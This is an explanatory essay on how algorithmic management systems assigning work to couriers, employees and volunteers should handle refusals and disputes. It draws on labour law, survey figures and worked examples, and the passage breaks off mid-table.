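# How AI systems that assign work to people should handle refusal and contestation

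## How software assigns work to people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline people at work. Researchers introduced the term in 2015 to describe ride-hailing companies, whose drivers took instructions from an app and rarely dealt with a human supervisor. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) traces the practice from there into transport firms, banks, hospitals and factories. Some of the software learns from data, and much of it only applies fixed "if this, then that" rules that a programmer wrote, but a person can lose a shift to either kind.

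An allocation system is software that decides or proposes who does which task or shift. Its operator is the company, public body or charity that runs and is responsible for it. The people who get the assignments are either workers, who are paid, or volunteers, who are not.

### Four assignments, step by step

Wolt, a Finnish delivery company, chooses a courier for each order using couriers' precise locations, the pick-up and delivery places, and its own time estimates. *Algorithmic Transparency*, Wolt's report on its own software, also lists as factors the vehicle the courier has declared (bicycle, motorcycle or car) and any special capability, such as training to carry pharmacy orders. Wolt offers the delivery to one courier at a time, and if that courier rejects it, the system has to find another.

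DoorDash, the American company that owns Wolt, names two goals for its assignment system: efficient offers, so that couriers can earn as much as possible, and fast, punctual delivery. The program takes the status of every available courier and every open order, generates possible routes and picks the best in real time. DoorDash engineers explain that in an older version each route held a single delivery, which made the task a standard matching problem. The program assigned one courier to each order so that the total time couriers needed to reach their orders was as short as possible.

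A small invented example shows what that means for the person holding the phone.

| Minutes to reach | Pizza | Curry |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 12 |

Ana is closer than Ben to both restaurants, and closest to the pizza. If she takes the pizza and Ben takes the curry, they ride for a total of 16 minutes. If they swap, the total is 11, so the program offers Ana the curry. If she refuses, the best remaining plan is the 16-minute one, which adds five minutes of riding and leaves the curry waiting seven minutes longer for a courier. An operator can calculate this, but Ana can't because she sees only one offer and knows nothing about Ben.

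Real systems handle thousands of orders and bundle several into one trip, so checking every combination is impractical. Even so, according to *Meituans Real Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms* (2025), the Chinese delivery company Meituan has cut average delivery time by 21 per cent and courier distance per order by 24 per cent since it introduced its dispatch system in 2019. Each refusal slightly reduces these gains.

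These are all companies' accounts of their own software. *Wolt*, an outside check by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, drew on interviews with three couriers. The couriers confirmed that Wolt's pay was transparent, but they described the algorithm differently than the company did.

Software that plans a shop's rota in advance takes in a sales forecast, each employee's contracted hours, skills and leave, and the legal limits on working time. It then looks for the cheapest rota that puts enough staff in the shop at each hour. Typically a manager checks the draft and publishes it. Riso and colleagues note that in ordinary workplaces the software more often supports a manager than replaces one, whereas on platforms it tends to run the whole process in real time. An employee who can't work on Saturday asks for a swap or tells the manager. But once the rota is published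 it is an instruction, and anyone who stays away without agreement has missed a shift.

Software can assign work without excluding employees from decisions. Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, describes a task-allocation program that BT, the British telecoms group, built for its mobile repair staff with their help. It matched jobs to people more accurately and saved money, and the repair staff kept a say in their schedules and could still react to unforeseen events.

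Suppose a charity has an app that moves unsold food from shops to shelters. A bakery reports forty loaves to be collected before eight. The app has the address, the deadline, each volunteer's location and stated availability, and perhaps a record of who usually responds. The aim is to get one person to the bakery in time without alerting the others so often that they mute the app. So it alerts a group of people nearby. Any of them can say no, usually by not responding, so it is hard to say that any one volunteer refused. If nobody takes the job, the app alerts a wider circle, a coordinator starts phoning people, or the bread is thrown away.

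The newest setting is a language model that messages staff, which some stores have used since 2026. It works mostly from text, including the operator's written instructions, the rota, the till records and employees' replies. It may have no formula to minimise, only a goal such as "keep the shop open and within budget", and it writes the messages that seem to serve that goal. Suppose it asks Tom to cover the evening and he answers, "I'd rather not, my knee is playing up." A delivery app has a button for declining work, but the model has to interpret whether Tom has refused, reported a health problem or started to negotiate. Depending on its interpretation and the powers the operator has given it, the model might ask a colleague, alert a human manager or try to persuade Tom.

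### Refusing an assignment and disputing it

Refusal is a person's decision not to do an assigned or offered task. Contestation is a claim that a decision, or the rule behind it, is wrong and should change. People often do both at once, and software often records both as a tap on "reject". A month of Ana's work shows the difference, along with some related cases.

A courier rejects a delivery because the restaurant is at the top of a steep hill. This is a refusal, because she doesn't want the job but doesn't think the system made a mistake. If an offer expires while she is mending a tyre, her silence might look like a no, but she never saw the offer. If she accepts a delivery, ignores the route on the map and cuts through the park, she is overriding the system, because she departs from what it prescribed while still doing the work.

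By the second week, Ana notices that most of her offers are for long trips. She finds that her account lists a motorcycle, but she rides a bicycle. She tells the company that the entry is wrong and asks for better-matched offers. This is contesting, and she can keep accepting every delivery while she does it. If she also formally asks for someone to review a particular decision, such as a lost bonus, that request is an appeal. On the third Saturday, she and forty others log off together and demand higher pay. This is a strike, a collective stoppage to change the terms of the work. At the end of the month, she quits by closing her account.

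The operator needs to respond differently to each of these. For the refusal, it needs to find another courier but doesn't need to settle who was right. For the contestation, somebody must check the vehicle entry, because finding another courier won't correct it. If the system counts everything as a declined offer, the motorcycle stays in Ana's account. The hill, the tyre and the wrong entry also all lower her acceptance rate, the share of offers she has accepted over a set period. If a low rate brings fewer or worse offers, she suffers a refusal penalty, which is a later loss of work, pay or standing because she refused.

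Workers who have no proper channel for their objections tend to express them in other ways. Riso and colleagues report that platform workers fake their GPS position, reject orders strategically and pass shifts to each other informally. The opacity of the systems makes this possible. Employees in conventional workplaces have less room for such tactics because supervisors can see and punish them more easily.

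### How common it is

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* provides the widest employer figures, from a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said that their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. For tools that give instructions, including those that allocate schedules and tasks, the figures were 90 per cent in the United States, 69 per cent in the European countries and 25 per cent in Japan.

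These numbers somewhat overstate how widely the tools are used. A firm counted as an adopter if it had even one of fifteen listed tools, however few people the tool affected, and the survey left out firms with fewer than 20 employees. Riso and colleagues compare it with a 2024 survey of more than 41,000 European workplaces, large and small, which covered a narrower question. Only 9 per cent of those workplaces had machines or computers that automatically allocated tasks, working time or shifts.

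Surveying workers is a better way to learn how many people get their work from software. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that a computer program allocates tasks to 18 per cent of EU employees and determines the hours of 10 per cent. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's in-house research service, reports 21 per cent for tasks and 24 per cent for rosters or shifts.

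The figures for tasks agree fairly well, but those for shifts don't. The Joint Research Centre's shift figure is higher, even though its question was stricter and asked about systems with "little or no human input". The question also mentioned tablets, smartphones and apps, so some people may have said yes because they get their rota by phone, regardless of who drew it up. It seems safe to say that about a fifth of EU workers get tasks from software. For shifts, any figure from a tenth to a quarter is defensible.

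*EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) summarises a Eurobarometer poll of small and mid-sized EU companies, which found that 42 per cent used AI or algorithmic management. Of those users, 30 per cent applied it to logistics, planning and staff scheduling. But the companies described only 2 per cent of decisions as fully automated, and 49 per cent said they did not trust such systems with decisions about staff.

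American and European firms differ most in whether they use software to sanction workers. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) cites OECD data showing that 67 per cent of American firms do so, against 4 per cent in Europe. Among managers whose firms use these tools, 28 per cent told the OECD that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent said they could not follow the software's logic. Managers who can't follow the logic can't give much of a reason to an employee who asks for one.

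### Employees, self-employed workers and volunteers

The risk of refusing work depends heavily on a person's legal status. An employee has agreed to follow the employer's reasonable instructions during working hours, so a refusal can lead to a warning or dismissal unless the law or the contract recognises the reason, such as serious danger. A self-employed worker sells services job by job and can turn any job down. Wolt (2022) told an EU advisory body that self-employed couriers decide if, when and how much they work, may reject tasks and may send a substitute. But self-employed workers have less protection. The operator may have no duty to offer the next job, and it can end the relationship by deactivation, which means suspending or closing the worker's account. Volunteers generally have no legal duty to turn up, so an operator that annoys them has little recourse if they stop coming.

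Whether people who work through apps are employees or self-employed is in dispute, and the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 tries to settle it. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* summarises its main measure, a rebuttable presumption of employment. If the facts point to control by the platform, the law treats the person as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains that the Directive also grants rights to information, to human review of significant decisions and to contest those decisions. The Directive covers software that only supports a human decision, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by having somebody click "approve".

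About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to a figure cited in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Few have these protections in national law yet. All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to adopt them, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

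The rules for ordinary employees are patchier. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the Directive covers only platform work and that the EU's AI Act misses tools outside its definition of AI. Data protection law does apply, but an operator can comply with it and still impose an unfair schedule. Where a country has adopted the Directive, a courier may therefore have a clearer right to challenge an automated assignment than a cashier whose rota is set by software. The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that may fill some of the gap. Volunteers also fall outside the Directive, because it concerns work for payment.

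Whatever the person's status, the operator must settle three things. The first is when it must accept a refusal and what consequences the person may face for it later. The second is what explanation it owes someone who asks why a job came to them or went to somebody else. The third is who will review a decision that someone believes is wrong, and whether the reviewer can change it.

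## Deciding which refusals to accept

When a courier, a shop assistant or a volunteer refuses a task, the operator can follow one of three rules: accept the refusal without asking why, accept it only if the person gives a good enough reason, or overrule the person by insisting on the task or attaching a consequence to not doing it. An operator that has never discussed the matter still follows one of these rules, because its software responds in some way every time somebody taps "reject".

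Most operators need all three, for different people and situations. Deference means accepting a refusal because the decision belongs to the person who made it. The arguments for it start from consent, freedom, knowledge and safety. They don't all lead to the same rule, and some protect volunteers much better than employees.

### Arguments for deference

The argument from consent is that people only have to take orders they have agreed to take. Volunteers and self-employed workers have not agreed to take orders about which jobs to do, so they can turn down any job without giving the operator a reason.

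The argument applies only to people who really are self-employed. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, lists facts that should outweigh the contract's label, such as a worker's inability to negotiate prices, build up their own clients or choose how to work. De Stefano is a law professor who assisted the workers' side in negotiating that convention, but the point is awkward for operators regardless, because a company that overrules its self-employed couriers supplies evidence that they are employees. Workers are also less free to decline if they are penalised for refusing, as are those described in the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies*.

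A volunteer who has promised to collect forty loaves, or a courier with a hot meal in her bag, has agreed to do a job that other people now rely on. She can still stop, since nobody may force her to continue, but she owes the operator prompt notice and, if she can manage it, a handover. The argument from consent therefore fully covers turning down an offer but only partly covers abandoning an accepted job.

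Employees have agreed to take orders, so accepting their refusals needs a different argument. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers one in her lectures *When the Market Was "Left"* and *Private Government*. A private government, in her sense, can give people orders and punish them for disobeying, while treating its reasons as none of their business. She argues that most American workplaces fit this description, because employers can usually dismiss people for any reason or none, and most employees never negotiate the limits of their employer's authority.

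Anderson argues that employers have power over employees, against the standard objection that employees can quit. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, two economists she criticises, thought an employer had no more power over a typist than a shopper has over a grocer, since either side can walk away. Anderson replies that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She adds that Americans who quit lose their unemployment insurance, so quitting often costs them more than dismissal would. Employers also have milder punishments than dismissal, such as inconvenient hours, too few hours or more dangerous tasks, and an allocation system can impose all of them automatically.

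Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, apply this line of thought to software. They define domination as a power to interfere with someone's choices in ways that the person cannot control. Penalising an option counts as interference, however small the penalty. In an example they take from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a person can choose X, Y or Z. If somebody penalises Z, the options become X, Y and "Z-minus". Similarly, if refusing a job moves a courier down the queue, she no longer has the option to refuse without penalty.

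Without the word "control", this would make almost any rule unacceptable. Suppose the members of a delivery cooperative vote that anyone who drops an accepted order goes to the back of the queue the next morning. That is a penalty, but the members made it and can repeal it. Muldoon and Raekstad favour cooperatives for this reason and name CoopCycle, a European federation of them, as a model. A member who lost the vote may not feel she controls the rule, so even a cooperative needs a way for members to appeal.

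Anderson does not think that employees should have a veto over every task either. In IPPR's interview *How employers rule our lives*, she accepts that any complex organisation needs a hierarchy and objects only to unaccountable power. The argument from freedom therefore supports giving employees published rules, reasons for decisions and a way to appeal. It also applies to generous operators because, as Muldoon and Raekstad point out, a company that uses its power kindly still has the power. A courier may be able to refuse jobs without penalty only because couriers are scarce, so the promise to accept refusals should be in a contract or collective agreement that the operator cannot change alone.

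The argument from knowledge is more practical. A courier can see that a road is flooded while the software's map shows it as open. When a worker refuses because of information the system lacks, the operator gets a better result by listening.

Both conditions often hold, but neither always does. Workers know about the road, the weather and their own physical condition, but the system has everyone else's location. When Ana turned down the curry, she knew how far away it was, but only the operator knew that Ben was even further away. Some workers also refuse only because of the pay.

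The knowledge argument also favours asking for a reason, since an operator learns nothing about the flood from a bare "no". The consent argument, however, implies that volunteers and self-employed workers do not have to give one. An operator can respect both arguments by inviting a reason and accepting the refusal whatever the answer.

### Arguments for overruling

Employees normally have a duty to follow reasonable instructions, and Anderson fairly sets out the economic case for it. No contract can list everything a job might require, so an employer buys open-ended authority to move people between tasks, replace absentees and deal with surprises. Between the Civil War and the First World War, some New England factories tried to operate without this authority. Self-employed contractors each made one part or stage of a product and sold it on to the next. They kept renegotiating their rates,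 hoarded information and delayed innovations to gain leverage in bargaining, and hierarchical firms eventually replaced them. If employees could refuse every reassignment without penalty, a shop would have a small version of this problem each time somebody called in sick.

This supports authority over tasks during the hours the employee has agreed to work. As Anderson complains, it doesn't justify American employers' power over people's lives off duty. By the same reasoning, it gives an employer very little claim on an employee's free Saturday. Instructions must also be reasonable, which rules out illegal tasks and tasks the employee isn't trained to do safely.

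Second, a refusal usually burdens someone else. If Tom won't work the evening, his colleague Priya may have to. Software that learns who tends to agree will ask those people more often, so timid people end up working the shifts that confident people refuse. Refusals can also mean that customers get their food late or a patient goes without care.

These harms are real, but operators can prevent many of them. An operator that schedules no spare staff helps create its own emergencies. The Chicago Office of Labor Standards' *Fair Workweek Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2024) explains that the city's rules on shift work bar employers from making people who cannot work find their own substitutes. That seems the right starting point. The operator should look for the replacement, and whether it may then overrule the refusal should depend on the size of the harm, which a late food delivery is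 never enough to justify.

The last worry is strategic refusal, when people refuse work to gain something. Riso and colleagues found platform workers doing this. For self-employed workers it is often ordinary bargaining, since they can turn down a bad price and the operator can offer a better one. Lying is different, as when a courier reports a danger that doesn't exist to avoid a dull delivery. *Imminent Danger*, an older page from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, excluded refusals that were a disguised attempt to harass the employer or disrupt business.

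Suppose that giving a delivery to somebody else costs €10, that a courier sent into real danger is injured one time in twenty, and that an injury costs €20,000. Overruling a genuine warning then costs €1,000 on average. If a share *p* of warnings is genuine, overruling costs €1,000 × *p* per warning, while accepting costs €10. Overruling is cheaper only if *p* is below 0.01, so the operator would have to believe that more than 99 warnings in 100 were false.

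These figures are invented, but even if injuries were five times rarer, overruling would be worthwhile only if more than 95 per cent of warnings were false. An operator that suspects lying can accept the refusal now and review the person's record later, when nobody is in danger. The calculation changes if accepting a refusal is also dangerous, as it can be in a hospital.

### Refusing dangerous work

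Lawmakers have given safety more force than any other reason for refusing work. The argument rests on the view that no ordinary job is worth a serious injury and that a person in danger should not have to wait for permission to leave. The law also protects people who misjudge the danger, as long as their belief was reasonable.

Governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards in the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. Its *Convention concerning Occupational Safety and Health and the Working Environment* (1981), or Convention 155, protects workers from "undue consequences" if they leave a situation because they reasonably believe that it puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. They must report the danger to their supervisor at once, and the employer cannot make anyone go back while it lasts. In June 2022, the ILO's annual conference declared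 a safe and healthy working environment a fundamental right at work (ILO, 2023).

Convention 155 defines workers as employed persons, which leaves out self-employed couriers. Article 5 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention 193, gives nearly the same right to anyone who does paid work through a digital platform, whatever their employment status, and requires them to inform the platform without delay. De Stefano's examples include a rider who stops in severe weather, an exhausted driver who logs off and a cleaner who won't enter an unsafe home. In his reading, the ban on undue consequences also covers penalties that an automated system imposes.

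The newer convention is weaker in one respect, because its Article 5 lacks Convention 155's rule against sending people back while the danger lasts. Neither convention covers volunteers, although they can still leave.

Convention 193 is also not yet binding on any country. The conference adopted it in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, and it takes effect twelve months after two countries have ratified it. It therefore cannot apply anywhere before mid-2027, and then only in countries that ratify it. The United States voted against it, and MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, expect that the country will not ratify it.

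American employees have a narrower right under a federal regulation. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1980 in a case against the manufacturer Whirlpool. As CWA's *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*, a trade union fact sheet, recounts, two workers had refused to crawl out on a screen from which a colleague had fallen. Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, an internal OSHA memorandum, lists five conditions for protection:

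- The employee reasonably fears death or serious injury.
- The employee refuses in good faith.
- The employee has no reasonable alternative, such as a different task or a safer way to do the same one.
- There is too little time to remove the danger through the normal enforcement channels.
- The employee has, where possible, asked the employer to fix the problem without success.

Under the fourth condition, OSHA staff had dismissed complaints because the worker never phoned the agency, even when there had been no time to call. In one case, an employer fired a labourer about ten minutes after he refused to drive a forklift he said he had never learned to use. In another, a pipefitter stopped welding when the lights went out. Garrahan told investigators to ask whether the worker had a real chance to call. She also advised that the risk need not be "imminent", whereas under OSHA's public guidance,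 *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, employees must genuinely believe that an imminent danger exists.

In 2014, about 22 per cent of the cases before two internal review bodies involved a possible misapplication of the rule. If specialist investigators find it this hard to say which refusals qualify, an operator shouldn't let its software decide. The software can pass on the warning and pause the timer, and a person can investigate afterwards.

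Some American laws also protect refusals for reasons other than danger to the worker. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* explains that commercial drivers may refuse to drive if doing so would break a federal safety rule, or if they reasonably fear that the vehicle's condition could seriously injure the public. They too must first ask the employer to correct the problem.

Under most of these rules, the person should tell somebody about the danger. An app with only "accept" and "reject" buttons makes that hard. A separate button for reporting danger lets the courier tell somebody and keeps the refusal out of her acceptance rate.

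### Declining hours added at short notice

An employee has agreed to work only the hours on her published rota, at least for that week. Many American shops and restaurants used to adjust staffing by changing the rota at the last minute, and since 2015 some cities have restricted the practice through fair workweek laws. Lambert, Henly and colleagues (2025), in *How are Municipal-Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground?*, count ten municipalities and one state, Oregon, with such laws. Most of the laws let employees decline additional or different hours without giving a reason and without retaliation.

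The details vary by city. In Chicago, employees can refuse hours that the employer adds less than 14 days before the work schedule begins, and they normally get an extra hour's pay if they accept. They can also decline a shift that starts less than ten hours after their last one ended, or accept it at 1.25 times their normal rate. In New York City, fast food workers can refuse added hours, and employers pay a premium of $10 to $75 for each change to the schedule. The city's retail law requires only 72 hours' notice.

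Under these laws, scheduling software has to treat an added shift as an offer, so it can't put the shift in Tom's calendar and wait for him to object. Chicago waives the extra pay if both sides agree to the change in writing beforehand. Seattle waives it if an employee volunteers in response to a mass message about a colleague's absence. This gives managers a reason to ask everybody at once, which also makes it easier to say no, because nobody has to turn the manager down personally.

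Lambert and colleagues cite earlier research on managers in Seattle and Chicago, which found that some workplaces applied the laws much better than others. Employers outside these cities can also treat a task assigned during agreed hours as an instruction and extra hours as an offer the worker may decline.

### Hard cases

Ana, a courier, is 300 metres from a customer when she finds the underpass flooded, though the map shows it as open. She reports the danger and turns round. This refusal is easy to accept, and the operator shouldn't ask for a photograph until she is somewhere safe. The operator should probably pay her as well, because a courier who will lose the fee has a reason to risk going through the water. Convention 193 does not define "undue consequences", so it leaves open whether she may lose the fee.

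Deciding what to do with the meal Ana refused to deliver is harder. An ordinary dispatch program will offer it to Ben, who may need the money and accept. If nobody accepts, some programs will raise the pay, which tempts the people who need it most. Article 5 protects Ben only once he has reason to believe there is a danger, and so far only Ana has that reason. The operator should stop sending anyone that way until somebody has checked the road, since this would only delay a few meals if Ana was wrong. At the very least, it should pass on her warning with the offer.

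**Avoiding a poor district.** A self-employed driver gets 200 ride requests in a month. He refuses 25 of the 40 from Northfield, a poor district (63 per cent), and 40 of the 160 from elsewhere (25 per cent). This looks like discrimination, but the operator should compare his refusal rates for trips of similar length before accusing him.

| Requests refused | Northfield | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
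| Short trips | 24 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Long trips | 1 of 8 | 16 of 128 |
| All trips | 25 of 40 | 40 of 160 |

In this invented example, the driver refuses three quarters of short trips and an eighth of long ones, wherever they start. He is avoiding short trips, and most of Northfield's trips are short. Residents there wait just as long whatever his motive, so the operator should still address the problem, by paying more for short trips. If he had refused Northfield trips more often than trips of the same length elsewhere, the operator would have had grounds to ask him for an explanation.

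A driver might refuse a job in Northfield, saying the district is dangerous. If he was robbed on a particular street last week, he has a specific reason to avoid that street. A belief that the whole district is dangerous at all hours is a much weaker reason, because the safety rules protect people who leave a dangerous situation, not people who avoid an entire district.

Some operators prevent this kind of selection by hiding information. Muldoon and Raekstad cite a study of Uber in which drivers saw a passenger's rating but not the destination, and so had little basis for deciding whether to accept. Hiding the destination protects residents of unpopular districts, but it also stops drivers from using what they know about a route or avoiding a long trip at the end of a tiring day. Checking refusals for patterns afterwards seems better, if the operator actually does it.

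When a driver arrives, sees that the passenger has a guide dog and cancels, the consent argument protects him only from being made to drive. He is self-employed and may turn down any job, but that doesn't oblige the operator to keep sending him passengers if he leaves blind people on the pavement. Convention 193 doesn't protect him either. It prohibits deactivation on discriminatory or unlawful grounds, and losing an account for discriminating against passengers is not discrimination against the driver.

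In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires taxi and minicab drivers to carry assistance dogs at no extra charge. Drivers with a medical reason, such as a severe allergy, can apply for an exemption certificate. This is a good model for an allocation system because the driver raises the problem before a passenger is waiting, so the system can avoid matching that driver with passengers who have assistance dogs. If a driver without a certificate refuses, the operator should first send another car immediately, since forcing an unwilling driver on the passenger helps neither of them. Then a person should hear both accounts. Drivers rarely give "guide dog" as the reason for cancelling, so the operator needs to give passengers a way to report it.

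A nurse's shift is ending, her relief has not arrived, and she refuses the hospital software's request to stay. In a nearly identical case, Chicago's ordinance bars an employee with the necessary skills from refusing the extra hour needed to finish a patient's dialysis session. The ordinance doesn't cover the many registered nurses who earn more than its pay ceiling ($31.85 an hour in 2024), but its reasoning applies to them too. The patient is already relying on the nurse, nobody else can help, and the demand ends with the session.

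The exception is a poor model in other ways. It also covers unexpected surges in demand for care, and Chicago counts a surge as unexpected even if the hospital forecast it, so hospitals have little reason to plan for one. The exception removes the nurse's extra pay too, and while the patient's need may explain why she has to stay, it doesn't explain why she should work at the ordinary rate. Chicago does keep her right to ten hours' rest between shifts in every case.

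If a nurse refuses because she is exhausted, patient safety becomes a reason to accept her refusal. A tired nurse can harm a patient, just as a faulty lorry can harm other road users, and American law protects drivers who refuse to take such a lorry out. The software can't judge whether the patient is at greater risk from a tired nurse or from being left without one. Whether a nurse can safely leave a patient is a clinical decision. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes a California law, signed in autumn 2026, that keeps such decisions with licensed health workers. A senior clinician should decide after trying every alternative, including doing the work personally. If no one else is available every Friday, the hospital is short of staff, and the nurse may reasonably stop treating the request as an emergency.

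### Matching the response to the refusal

The table applies these conclusions. Where two rows fit, the operator should follow the one nearer the top.

| Who refuses | Reason | Stakes | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Reasonable fear of serious danger, or an illegal task | Any, unless leaving would endanger someone else | Accept at once, without penalty. Send nobody else until a person has checked. |
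| Anyone in sole charge of a patient or other dependent person | Any | Leaving now would cause serious harm | A qualified person decides. They may ask the worker to stay until a handover, with extra pay and rest. |
| Driver of any status | The passenger's disability, race or similar | Equal access to the service | Send another driver immediately. A person then hears both sides and may impose a consequence. Arrange medical exemptions in advance. |
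| Volunteer or self-employed worker, before accepting | None needed | Any | Accept. Invite a reason but don't require one. |
| Volunteer or self-employed worker, after accepting | Change of mind | Somebody is relying on the job | Accept, and ask for prompt notice and a handover. Discuss it if it keeps happening. |
| Employee | None needed | Hours added to a published rota | Accept, and ask other people. |
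| Employee | Illness, caring duties or lack of training | A task or shift within agreed hours | Accept and reassign. A manager handles doubtful cases. |
| Employee | None, or simple dislike | A task within agreed hours | Ask for a reason. A manager may then insist. |

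## Making offers that people can turn down

A self-employed courier may turn down any job without giving a reason. That freedom means little if the app hides what the job involves, or if she gets worse work next week because she said no. Operators decide what the offer shows and how their software responds to a refusal.

### What the offer shows

Seattle regulates the content of offers in unusual detail. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle Human Rights Rules (SHRR) Chapter 240* (2024), which implements a city law on minimum pay for app-based workers, requires a company to show the worker the pay it guarantees, the estimated time and distance, and the addresses where the work will take place. If giving an exact address could endanger the customer, the company may give a location within 1,000 feet of it. The company must also pass on what it can reasonably find out about heavy or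 bulky goods, stairs and lifts. A courier with a bad back can then refuse an order that involves carrying twelve bottles of water up four flights of stairs before she cycles to the shop.

The company has to base its estimates on past travel and waiting times, and consider how accurate its earlier estimates were. Suppose it offers a courier €6 for a job it estimates at 20 minutes, which is €18 an hour. If the restaurant usually keeps couriers waiting another ten minutes, the real rate is €12 an hour, and a courier who would have refused that rate had no chance to do so.

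Uber treats some trip information as a reward. Drivers with Gold, Platinum or Diamond status in its loyalty scheme, Uber Pro, can see a trip's duration and direction before they accept. To use the feature, they must keep an acceptance rate of at least 85 per cent, which Uber says is for "balancing the marketplace". A driver who refuses four requests out of twenty falls below that rate, and Uber warns that they may lose the feature immediately.

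The 85 per cent threshold can be defended on the grounds that drivers who know the destination can avoid unpopular districts, and the threshold limits how many trips they can avoid. But drivers below it can still refuse as many trips as before. They do so without knowing the destination, and may turn down a trip that would have taken them home.

### Time to answer, silence and repeated prompts

Wolt and similar companies offer a delivery to one courier at a time, so an unanswered offer delays the customer's order. A short timer limits that delay, but a courier in traffic needs time to stop, read the offer and think.

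We can roughly estimate how much a longer timer delays the customer's order. If each courier accepts with probability *p*, then on average (1 − *p*)/*p* couriers pass on the offer before one accepts it. For an ordinary delivery with *p* = 0.6, the average is two thirds. Even if everyone who doesn't want the job lets the timer run out, a 15-second timer delays the order by 10 seconds on average and a 60-second timer delays it by 40.

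A job that only one courier in five would take is refused four times on average before someone accepts it. Waiting through those refusals takes four minutes with a 60-second timer and one minute with a 15-second timer. A generous timer therefore adds little delay to ordinary jobs, and for unpopular ones the operator can ask several couriers at once or raise the pay.

When an offer expires without an answer, the program should ask someone else, as it would after a refusal, and never treat the silence as acceptance. Uber once came close to treating silence as acceptance with its shared rides. *'Don't take a poo!'*, a study based on interviews, focus groups and a drivers' forum, describes how the company automatically dispatched these rides to drivers, who could face penalties for refusing them.

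An unanswered offer also shouldn't lower a courier's acceptance rate, because she may never have seen it. Some couriers will leave the app running while they have lunch, so the app can pause offers after, say, three unanswered ones in a row and ask the courier whether she is still working. She could resume with one tap, and the pause would not go on her record.

Repeated prompts pressure people to accept work they have refused, without formally overruling them. If Ana declines a €6 delivery and the app offers it again at €8, she has something new to consider. If it offers the same job at the same price three times, or asks "Are you sure?" whenever she declines, the operator is only making it more tiresome to refuse than to accept. A sensible rule is to repeat an offer only when the pay, deadline or another term has changed, and to show what has changed.

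### Many small choices

Lindsey Cameron, a professor at the Wharton business school, spent seven years studying ride-hailing work. In *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview about the research, she explains that a driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. In her view, each interaction produces consent, by which she means enthusiastic compliance with the rules. The choices are small but real, so drivers feel that they have a say.

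Cameron found that some drivers follow the app's suggestions closely, hoping this will benefit them. Others switch the app on and off, move to busier areas or decline several rides in a row to push up the price. Both groups stay online, which is one of the company's main aims, even though the second seems to be resisting the company. She calls the result a "good bad job". Most of the drivers enjoy the work, or at least prefer it to their alternatives, although it is insecure and offers no path to anything better.

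This research explains why drivers keep driving, but it doesn't measure what they lose by refusing or show that every choice in an app is a trick. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, which draws on interviews with 18 Uber drivers and a large forum archive, adds that Cameron's account implicitly assumes all drivers can use the same tactics. That assumption seems doubtful, because declining five rides in a row is easier for somebody earning pocket money than for somebody whose rent is due on Friday.

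A large number of refusals doesn't prove that people are free to refuse. Operators can learn more by checking whether a courier can rule out a whole kind of work, or log off for a week, without hurting her prospects. A courier who can switch off long trips decides once instead of declining eight of them a day.

Some couriers already have such filters. In New York City, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, rules in force since April 2022 let food couriers limit how far they will travel from a restaurant and decline to use certain bridges and tunnels. DoorDash's *New York City Dasher Rewards Program* includes "Store Pause", which blocks offers from a chosen store without lowering the courier's acceptance rate. Gold couriers can pause one store, Platinum couriers three, and Silver couriers none. A courier who has had trouble with a store has the same reason to avoid it whatever her tier.

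### What a refusal costs afterwards

Companies usually track a completion rate as well as an acceptance rate. A DoorDash policy document for Colorado defines the completion rate as the share of accepted deliveries that a courier completes. A courier who declines an offer delays the operator by a few seconds, but one who abandons an accepted delivery may leave a meal on a counter for half an hour. An operator that cares about reliability should therefore give completion far more weight than acceptance.

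Many platforms still reward people for accepting offers, usually through tiers. DoorDash's *Dasher Rewards Program* gives couriers increasing priority for high-paying orders as they move from Silver to Gold to Platinum. In areas covered by the *Overall Dasher Rating*, Platinum couriers get priority on all offers. Uber pays drivers at Gold and above 5 per cent more on most types of ride.

The table turns the acceptance rates that Uber requires of food couriers, and the one for seeing trip details, into numbers of refusals.

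| What the courier or driver gets | Acceptance rate needed | Refusals allowed in 20 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Uber Eats Pro Gold | 30%, or 50% in some markets | 14, or 10 |
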